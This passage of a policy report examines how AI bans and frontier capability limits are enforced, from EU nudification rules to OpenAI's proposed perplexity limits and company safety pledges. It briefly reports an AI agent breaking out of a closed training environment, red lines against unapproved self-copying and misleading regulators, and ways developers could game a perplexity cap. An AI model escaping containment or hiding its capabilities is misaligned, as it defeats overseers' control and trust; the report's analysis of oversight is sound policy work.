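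Denmark was ready early partly because its law was narrow. The law covered only the banned practices, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), and left the rest of the Act for later. As a result, Denmark had no supervisor for the rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes when they began to apply in August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported.

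### Danish inspections and an Italian warning

Denmark's early start led to the first known inspections for banned AI practices. In September 2026 Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish digital agency, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first checks, in telemarketing and other fields. That was 19 months after the bans applied and 13 months after Danish authorities could act on them. Inspections raise the chance of detecting practices that outsiders can't see, though they are not sanctions.

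The agency supervises five of the original eight bans, including the one on inferring emotions, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. That ban may explain the interest in telemarketing, since call centres can buy software that judges a speaker's mood from their voice. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not use such software to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'.

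The Italian case also concerned workers. Myndoor, a small company near Milan, sells an add-on for the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employees can choose to switch it on, and it then analyses their messages for signs of stress. An employer could request a weekly report on average stress levels if at least ten workers were using the tool. Press reports prompted the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, to inspect the company in June 2025.

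The Garante issued a formal warning in May 2026, 11 months later, and imposed no fine. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) found that Myndoor had provided a report to only one employer, which could not identify individuals from it, though a future employer might be able to. In a firm with 12 employees, for example, an average for ten of them reveals something about almost everyone. The authority told Myndoor to ensure that employers could not obtain such information, even indirectly.

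PPC Land (2026) accurately calls the Garante's warning to Myndoor one of the first European enforcement actions to invoke both the GDPR and the AI Act. But the warning is weak evidence that anyone has enforced the AI Act, because the Garante used its GDPR powers and cited the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in support. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning* (2026) notes that the authority closed the investigation without establishing a violation.

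It is also doubtful that the ban covers Myndoor's product, which analyses text. The ban's wording refers simply to inferring emotions, but Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI* limits it to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or facial expression, as do the Commission's guidelines. If the Danish reading is right, a company could avoid the ban by judging its workers' moods from their emails instead of their faces. The Garante's approach would prevent this, but only in combination with Italian employment law, which already forbids employers to collect such information.

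The investigation may still have changed the product. In December 2025, six months after the inspection, Myndoor told the Garante that it had rebuilt its system to identify users only by an anonymous code. It also said the system had automatically stopped producing reports for its one customer because too few employees were using it. The company described the redesign as a technical improvement, so the inspection may not have been the cause.

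Some websites have reported much tougher enforcement, including fines that no authority has announced. *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026) claims that the European Commission imposed three fines totalling €18.4 million on 14 February 2026 for poor documentation of high-risk AI systems. The story doesn't fit the law, because the duties on high-risk systems did not apply at the time and enforcing them was mainly a job for national authorities. The reported date was also a Saturday.

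### The ban on nudification tools

Nudification tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026) dates their first wave of popularity to 2017, years before the EU banned them. Before the ban, EU law dealt with the resulting images only indirectly, as breaches of privacy or transparency rules. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers wanted to fill this gap.

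A public outcry came at the start of 2026, after users of X, Elon Musk's social network, had its chatbot Grok generate large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. X blamed the users for their requests, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. X restricted the feature in January, before the EU had a specific ban.

The EU then acted quickly by its own standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that Parliament approved the ban in June by 423 votes to 57. It began to apply on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal. The original eight bans had taken almost four years from the Commission's proposal to their first day. The new ban was faster partly because lawmakers could add it to a bill already under way. That bill's stated purpose was to solve problems in applying the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2026), and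 much of it was meant to make compliance easier.

The ban forbids companies from offering systems in the EU that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that it also covers general image generators and chatbots unless they have adequate technical safeguards. OpenAI and Google, for example, block requests for nudes of real people, but users can get around the blocks. The rule is close to a bright line for a site whose only function is to undress people in images, but it works more like a standard for a general chatbot, because an authority would have to decide how often a safeguard may fail and still be adequate.

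Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to control. Someone who removes the safeguards from such a model becomes legally responsible for the new version. This keeps the original developer from being liable for every misuse, but it also moves responsibility from a well-known company to someone the authorities may never find.

On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how these tools reached people through their services and what they were doing to prevent it, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they do not count as enforcement of the AI Act. Its guidelines on the new ban were still a draft, open for comments until January 2027.

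Questioning the large platforms makes sense because the tools' operators are often out of reach. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found sexualised deepfakes linked to 50 members, including about one in six of the women. They concluded that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore, while EU law places its strongest duties on the largest platforms.

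App stores may not be the best place to start. The Commission says they are often the main route to these tools, but Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, found no apps made specifically for creating nudes in Apple's or Google's stores, while a Google search quickly led to websites offering the service. Both could be right if people use general photo-editing apps to create nudes. If Offlimits is right about the dedicated tools, changing search results would probably reduce their use more than action by app stores would.

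The fines are also a weaker deterrent for small operators. The maximum is usually €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with sales of €2 million a year, 17% of them (€340,000) in the EU, could be fined at most €140,000. If more than about 41% of its EU sales were profit, it would earn more from them in one year than the maximum fine, even if it were certain to be fined and to pay.

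### Nine of the ten largest sites were still online

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that on the morning the ban took effect, people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites. The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published the same finding in research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned. The two reports are not independent, because Shultz worked on both. The Greens had campaigned for the ban and wanted the Commission to enforce it, but anyone in Germany with a browser could have checked whether the sites opened.

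The tenth site seems to have closed. It was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), which would have put it within reach of an EU authority. That fits the prediction that bans mainly bind those an authority can reach, but one site is very little evidence, and it may have closed for another reason.

The scan is mainly evidence about whether operators complied in advance. It shows almost nothing about enforcement, because no authority could have investigated a site and shut it down within hours. The operators had known since July that the ban was coming, and at most one of the ten biggest withdrew because of it. ZTE's American suppliers, by contrast, stopped selling to it almost as soon as the US government told them to.

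The ban allows systems with adequate safeguards, so an accessible site may be legal. To test for safeguards, the researchers uploaded a realistic picture of a nonexistent person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six displayed a nude for free. The sites' main precaution was to ask users to confirm that they had consent.

This makes it likely that most of the sites are breaking the law, but it doesn't prove it. The ban protects identifiable people, so a site could in theory comply by refusing photographs of real people while accepting invented faces, although nothing suggests that any site does. Mantzarlis and Shultz had good reason to avoid real photographs. They suggest that regulators either inspect how the sites process images or permit tests with pictures donated by volunteers.

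The investigation was probably more useful for finding companies that authorities could pressure. The sites depended on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and at least two sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one site. The FCC had more success cutting off phone companies than collecting fines from robocallers, and the same approach might work here.

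A second scan in 2027 would be more informative if it followed the same operators, including any that reopened under new names, and measured visits as well as access. If the authorities closed five of the ten sites but most of their users moved to the other five, half the sites would be gone, but visits from the EU would stay close to 6.3 million a month.

### AI voices in robocalls

The FCC took a shorter route to a ban. On 8 February 2024, it ruled that the "artificial" voices covered by the 1991 robocall law include AI-generated voices. The ruling came 18 days after New Hampshire voters received the calls imitating President Biden, although the agency had begun studying AI calls the previous November. It took effect at once because the FCC was interpreting an existing ban and did not need a new law from Congress.

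The ruling also simplified investigations. The law treats prerecorded and artificial voices alike, so an investigator who hears an unlawful recorded message doesn't have to establish whether a person or a computer produced it. But the ruling didn't make callers easier to find or fines easier to collect.

The FCC fined Steve Kramer for falsifying the caller ID on the Biden calls, so the fine did not test the new interpretation. There is no public sign that he has paid. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges over the calls.

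### Italy's orders against chatbots

Italy has used the GDPR to act against AI products faster than any other EU country. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. The regulator was concerned about children and emotionally vulnerable people, and the app had no effective age check.

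On 30 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Garante issued a similar order against OpenAI. Its reasons included the lack of an age check and doubts about OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy within about a day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age question, clearer information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

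The Garante acted faster still against the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the company about its data practices. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority's annual report, Garante Privacy (2026), presents the order as the start of a year in which the authority also dealt with companion chatbots and deepfakes.

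The DeepSeek order seems to have achieved less than the one against OpenAI. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could apparently still use the chatbot. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether the company adequately warned users about false answers, which it would have had little reason to do if the chatbot were no longer available in Italy. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian customers and cooperated, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it.

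### Do orders come faster than fines?

In each of these cases, the authority's first order or warning came well before any fine.

| Case | First order or warning | Fine | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | February 2023 | €5 million, April 2025 | 26 months |
| ChatGPT | March 2023 | €15 million, December 2024 | 21 months |
| Biden calls | February 2024, a letter to the phone company | $6 million on Kramer, September 2024 | 8 months |
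| DeepSeek | January 2025 | None announced | At least 22 months |

The Italian orders were quick because they were provisional. The GDPR lets an authority restrict data processing while it is still investigating, so the Garante did not first have to prove a breach. It can impose a fine only after finishing its investigation and considering the company's defence. OpenAI appealed against its fine, which further delayed a final decision.

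Final orders take about as long as fines, because authorities usually issue both in the same decision. Ireland issued its order to TikTok together with a fine after 43 months. Austria's order to YouTube took more than six years, although it involved no fine. Even the warning in the Myndoor case took 11 months. Emergency orders do come faster than fines, but orders in general do not.

As in the Clearview case, the Garante didn't have to wait for a lead authority, because OpenAI, Luka and DeepSeek had no European headquarters when it acted. OpenAI has since made Ireland its European base, so a similar complaint against it would now normally go to the Irish authority. The GDPR still lets other authorities take urgent temporary measures in their own countries.

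A fast order does not always stop the conduct. In October 2025, 14 months before the scan, the Garante issued an emergency order against Clothoff, a nudification service whose operator was based in the British Virgin Islands. At the time of the scan, nine of the ten most popular services were still available in Italy, though the researchers did not publicly name the sites they tested, so Clothoff may not have been among them. OpenAI complied within about a day because it had paying customers and a reputation to protect. An anonymous offshore operator can ignore an order, and the authority then has to persuade or compel search engines, hosting companies and payment firms to cut the service off.

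## Proposed limits on frontier AI capabilities

A limit on what frontier models can do would be much harder to check than the ban on nudification sites, because a developer can break it in private. No country appears to have put such a limit into law. So far there are only a handful of proposals, the companies' own promises, and some legal powers that governments created for other purposes.

### From Beijing to Congress

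In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a consensus statement in Beijing on five red lines for AI. It says no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. An AI system also should not consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do these things.

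Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" make most of these lines closer to standards than to rules. The line on self-improvement is clearer but easy to comply with. If an AI system rewrites its own training code and an engineer approves each change, the developer has arguably not crossed it. The scientists wanted developers to prove that their models would not cross the lines and governments to register large training runs, but they had no power to require either.

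The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and left the choice of lines to them. In early December there was still no international agreement, and one seemed unlikely before the deadline.

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

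The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine *Reason*, which opposes the bill, reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. If so, violators would be easy to find, but the bill would be very hard to pass. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

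On 30 November, OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

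| Proposal | What it would forbid | How anyone would detect a breach | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Five abilities and behaviours, such as unapproved self-copying | Developers' tests, registration of large training runs | Nobody unless governments adopt it |
| Global Call | Lines that governments would choose | Left to the agreement | Left to the agreement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | Comparing systems with the list of traits | The US government, if the bill passes |
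| OpenAI's limits | Passing a capability limit without adequate safeguards | Perplexity and other measurements | Nobody named |

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the OpenAI post, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text, since nobody can break a limit that has no number, but it may be unfair to OpenAI's motives. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September, and that the company says this set it back against competitors.

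Other developers describe the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company feels able to stop alone. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), staff were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. The July signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, which is easier to endorse than a specific numerical limit. Even so, it is unusual for an industry to ask for restraint on its own most valuable activity.

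### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's suggested number comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

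log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the "loss". Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.61. The log-perplexity is therefore 4.61 ÷ 4 = 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

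overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the scores that OpenAI released. The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average (geometric) probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
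| Range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the scores on computer code it had kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so scores on other text would probably be higher.

Pachocki defends perplexity as a measure by arguing that new and surprising abilities mostly come from better prediction. If so, perplexity gives a general warning even about abilities nobody has thought to test for. It also works regardless of how much of the development AI does. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that perplexity has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

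The main alternative is a cap on computing power. Inspectors could check it by tracking chips, without access to the model, but developers keep learning to do more with the same chips. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could stay under the cap and match a run that once needed nine times as much computing power. A perplexity limit would account for that progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes this point from a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is much better than computing power alone.

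Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Even if a precise perplexity score defined the limit, somebody would still have to judge whether the new monitoring method was good enough for developers to pass it.

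It is also hard to know where to set the limit. The gap in score between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematics is 0.15, which looks small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 might be well below the score at which dangerous abilities appear, or just above it.

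### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own perplexity curve with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the score an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things such as solving problems and writing working code. Kaplan compares several OpenAI models on a combined score for general capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable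 o3.

Mowshowitz notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, except GPT-4.5. Pretraining has improved quickly again only since GPT-5.3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months under a cap on pretraining (range 16 to 34). Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a cap could achieve, since developers would put more effort into other methods. He also doubts that the result carries over neatly to the closed models of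 OpenAI and Anthropic, which matter most here.

Kaplan also objects that developers can very easily worsen the score without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test passage makes the model's perplexity infinite, although the model may still be extremely capable.

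In a subtler version, suppose the limit is 0.70 and a developer's model scores 0.65. The developer adds a meaningless token and makes the model always give it 10% of the probability. Every real token keeps 90% of its former probability, so the score rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to about 0.755. The model now appears to be safely within the limit, although it still ranks the real tokens in the same order.

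An auditor who could inspect the model would spot this trick at once. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal abilities the developer had hidden. They also expect honest disputes about what counts as gaming, such as when a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once. When chip designers slowed one connection to satisfy the first US export limit, officials took a year to close the loophole. AI developers could probably change a training recipe faster than that.

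Kaplan also worries that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This is a good reason to limit both stages, but a weak argument against limiting only pretraining, unless the shift would do more harm than slower pretraining would prevent.

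The companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. A limit that ignored this difference would constrain Anthropic much more, which gives the company a commercial reason to dislike it. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. The published figures may contain others, since GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4 and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

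Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even an incomplete cap would buy time. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from using. If two years of discoveries would lower a model's score by 0.10, a company that broke a limit of 0.70 could reach 0.60 almost immediately. In Becker's terms, the gain from cheating grows every month the limit lasts, so the penalty would have to grow too. Nobody has yet proposed such a penalty.

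Kaplan would track perplexity along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica would also watch the last two closely. These three measures are more closely related to what people fear than perplexity is, but they are harder to calculate and require tests that experts can dispute. A workable limit would probably need several measures, taken by someone outside the company.

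### Promises the companies made

Developers already have their own red lines. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The same year, OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, or keep developing one whose risk remained "critical". In 2024 Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels", such as substantial help with cyberattacks, at which it would apply stronger protections.

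These policies were in some ways better specified than the Beijing statement. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic set a threshold for AI accelerating research enough to make two years of average progress in one. It estimated that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. It also applied if the company only expected such growth.

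All three companies later loosened their promises or tied them to what rivals do:

- OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- Google DeepMind has said that its protections would achieve much less if the rest of the industry didn't adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before it released the first model to which the standard applied, so that it no longer covered some employees with access to the models. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

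The revisions are understandable, because a company that stops alone loses customers and may not make anyone safer. But a promise that lapses when a competitor misbehaves holds only while every competitor behaves. A company can also change its own voluntary limit as soon as it becomes a burden, without the legislative votes that Illinois needed to narrow its biometric law.

In November 2026, findings by METR raised the question of whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's threshold for AI research. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Readers can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted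 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers accelerate.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's estimate doesn't settle whether the company was right, because METR compared the new pace with the pace in 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's 2024 definition used the average from 2018 to 2024.

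No public evidence shows that Anthropic stopped training models as a result. The next month, Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and offered to work with other companies on shared measures. This was a mild consequence for a company that had just reported crossing one of its own red lines. The episode suggests that an outsider with access can detect acceleration that a company plays down in its own report, but METR could not order Anthropic to do anything about it.

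OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, had already proposed a stricter procedure. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. The requirement would cover the stage of training that perplexity does not measure. However, OpenAI calls such safety cases an aspiration, and each developer would write its own.

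### Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

On paper, the European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers over frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens it trained on, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations (6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³), just over the threshold.

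A developer can legally pass the threshold, but must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for giving incorrect or misleading information, which matters when the developer holds most of the evidence.

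The office has sent information requests to AI companies and has been inquiring into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither step is a sanction, and the office appears to have imposed no fines under these powers in the first four months. That is too short a time to draw conclusions, because the large GDPR fines took years.

A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than the law does. In 2025 the Commission put the office's workforce at a little over 125, many of whom promoted AI or coordinated policy instead of supervising models. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also does little about models that developers don't release. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI has one with a better perplexity score than its public model, GPT-6.2.

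California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the state enforce what had been voluntary promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law's weakness is that a developer may revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

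The maximum fine is also small. It is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which the law sets at more than $500 million. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a single fine could reach $1 million in California and $1.5 billion in the EU.

New York came closer to adopting a capability red line. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard written as a ban. The governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final law takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

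### The June 2026 export directive

The fastest government action against a frontier developer so far was the US export directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Compliance reportedly took about 90 minutes. OpenAI took about a day to block ChatGPT in Italy, and ZTE's main operations stopped more than three weeks after the US order against it.

Export law is well suited to quick orders. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that an export needs a licence, and the requirement applies without a public rule or a trial. It used this power for Nvidia's H20 chips in April 2025. An AI company can also comply much faster than a manufacturer. Customers reach most of Anthropic's models through servers that the company or its cloud partners control, so it can change who has access without recalling anything. Nobody could restrict access this way to PGP once people abroad had copies, or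 to an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

Like ZTE's suppliers, Anthropic was easy to find and had a lot to lose by defying the US government. But an export order controls who may use a model, so the developer can keep training a stronger one at home. The government also didn't have to detect a hidden breach, because it already knew which company and models it wanted to restrict. Most of the work of enforcing a perplexity limit would be finding out which companies and models had breached it.

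## Forecasting which AI red lines will bind

Reference-class forecasting starts from what happened in similar past cases, then considers what is special about the new one. For example, a city planning a tram line would first check how late earlier tram lines opened, then adjust its engineers' schedule. The method grew out of 1970s research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who thought people rely too heavily on the details of their own project. Supporters of a new ban can make the same mistake because they know exactly how it is supposed to work.

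The main weakness of the method is that the forecast depends on which reference class the forecaster chooses. The EU's ban on nudification tools is a privacy rule, an AI rule and a rule about foreign websites, and each category has different past cases and a different success rate. Forecasters have to use judgment to choose between them, and someone with a strong opinion can usually find a class that supports it.

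### Fourteen earlier bans

The table covers 14 of the older bans. It shows the time from when each ban first applied to the first sanction, counting guilty pleas and settlements as sanctions. For the two GDPR bans, the end point is the first fine on the company named, since authorities may have fined less prominent companies earlier.

| Ban and starting year | Months to first sanction | Main targets | Payment | Did the conduct fall? |
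|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn darts, US, 1988 | Not known | Manufacturers, shops | Not known | Yes, for new sales |
| Robocalls without consent, US, 1991 | Not known | Small or anonymous callers | 0.003% of FCC fines, 2015–2019 | No |
| Children's data, US, 2000 | 12 | Small websites, later large firms | Settlements | Not known |
| Biometric data, Texas, 2001 | 274 | Meta, Google | Meta agreed to pay $1.4bn | Partly |
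| Calls to Do Not Call numbers, US, 2003 | Not known | Telemarketers | About 8% in FTC cases | Yes, among lawful sellers |
| Biometric data, Illinois, 2008 | More than 78 | Employers, Facebook | Facebook paid $650m | Partly |
| Roaming charges, EU, 2017 | Not known | Licensed operators | Not known | Yes |
| Supplying ZTE, US, 2018 | None in 3 months | ZTE's suppliers | None due | Yes, until the ban ended |
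| Data transfers, EU, 2018 | 60 | Meta | Unpaid in April 2026 | No |
| Face scraping, EU, 2018 | 45 | Clearview | Apparently none | No |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment, US, 2019 | None known | Subsidised carriers | None due | Partly, and slowly |
| Foreign-made parts for Huawei, US, 2020 | About 31 | Seagate | Seagate agreed to pay $300m | Partly |
| AI chips to China, US, 2022 | 36 | Brokers | Not known | Partly |
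| Chinese-controlled TikTok, US, 2025 | None in 22 | App stores, hosting firms | None due | Partly |

These bans are not a random sample, and several of the "partly" entries are debatable. For instance, the Texas ban may have had less effect than the table indicates, since Facebook closed its face-tagging feature before the state sued.

### The chance of a sanction within two years

The outcome after two years is known for ten of the bans, if those on ZTE's suppliers and TikTok count as failures to sanction anyone. Only the children's privacy rule produced a sanction in that time. That is a rate of 10%, but ten cases are too few to take the figure literally. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate. If k of n past cases had the outcome, the estimated chance for the next one is

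(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that, before anyone looked at the cases, every underlying rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Here it gives (1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 17%. Other reference classes give different estimates.

| Class | Sanctions within two years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bans with a known outcome | 1 of 10 | 17% |
| All 14, if none of the unknown cases had an early sanction | 1 of 14 | 13% |
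| All 14, if every unknown case had one | 5 of 14 | 38% |
| Personal data | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| US trade and security | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| EU bans with a known outcome | 0 of 2 | 25% |

The EU bans get a higher estimate than the full class, although neither led to a sanction within two years. This is because Laplace's rule starts at 50% with no cases, and two cases without a sanction don't lower the estimate very far. A narrower class is more similar to the new case, but its estimate depends more on the formula than on history.

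The estimate depends as much on what counts as a sanction as on which bans are included. If authorities had fined any company for an unlawful transfer or for face scraping by May 2020, and such a fine counted, three of the ten bans would have had an early sanction and the estimate would be 33%. A starting range of 15% to 35% seems reasonable.

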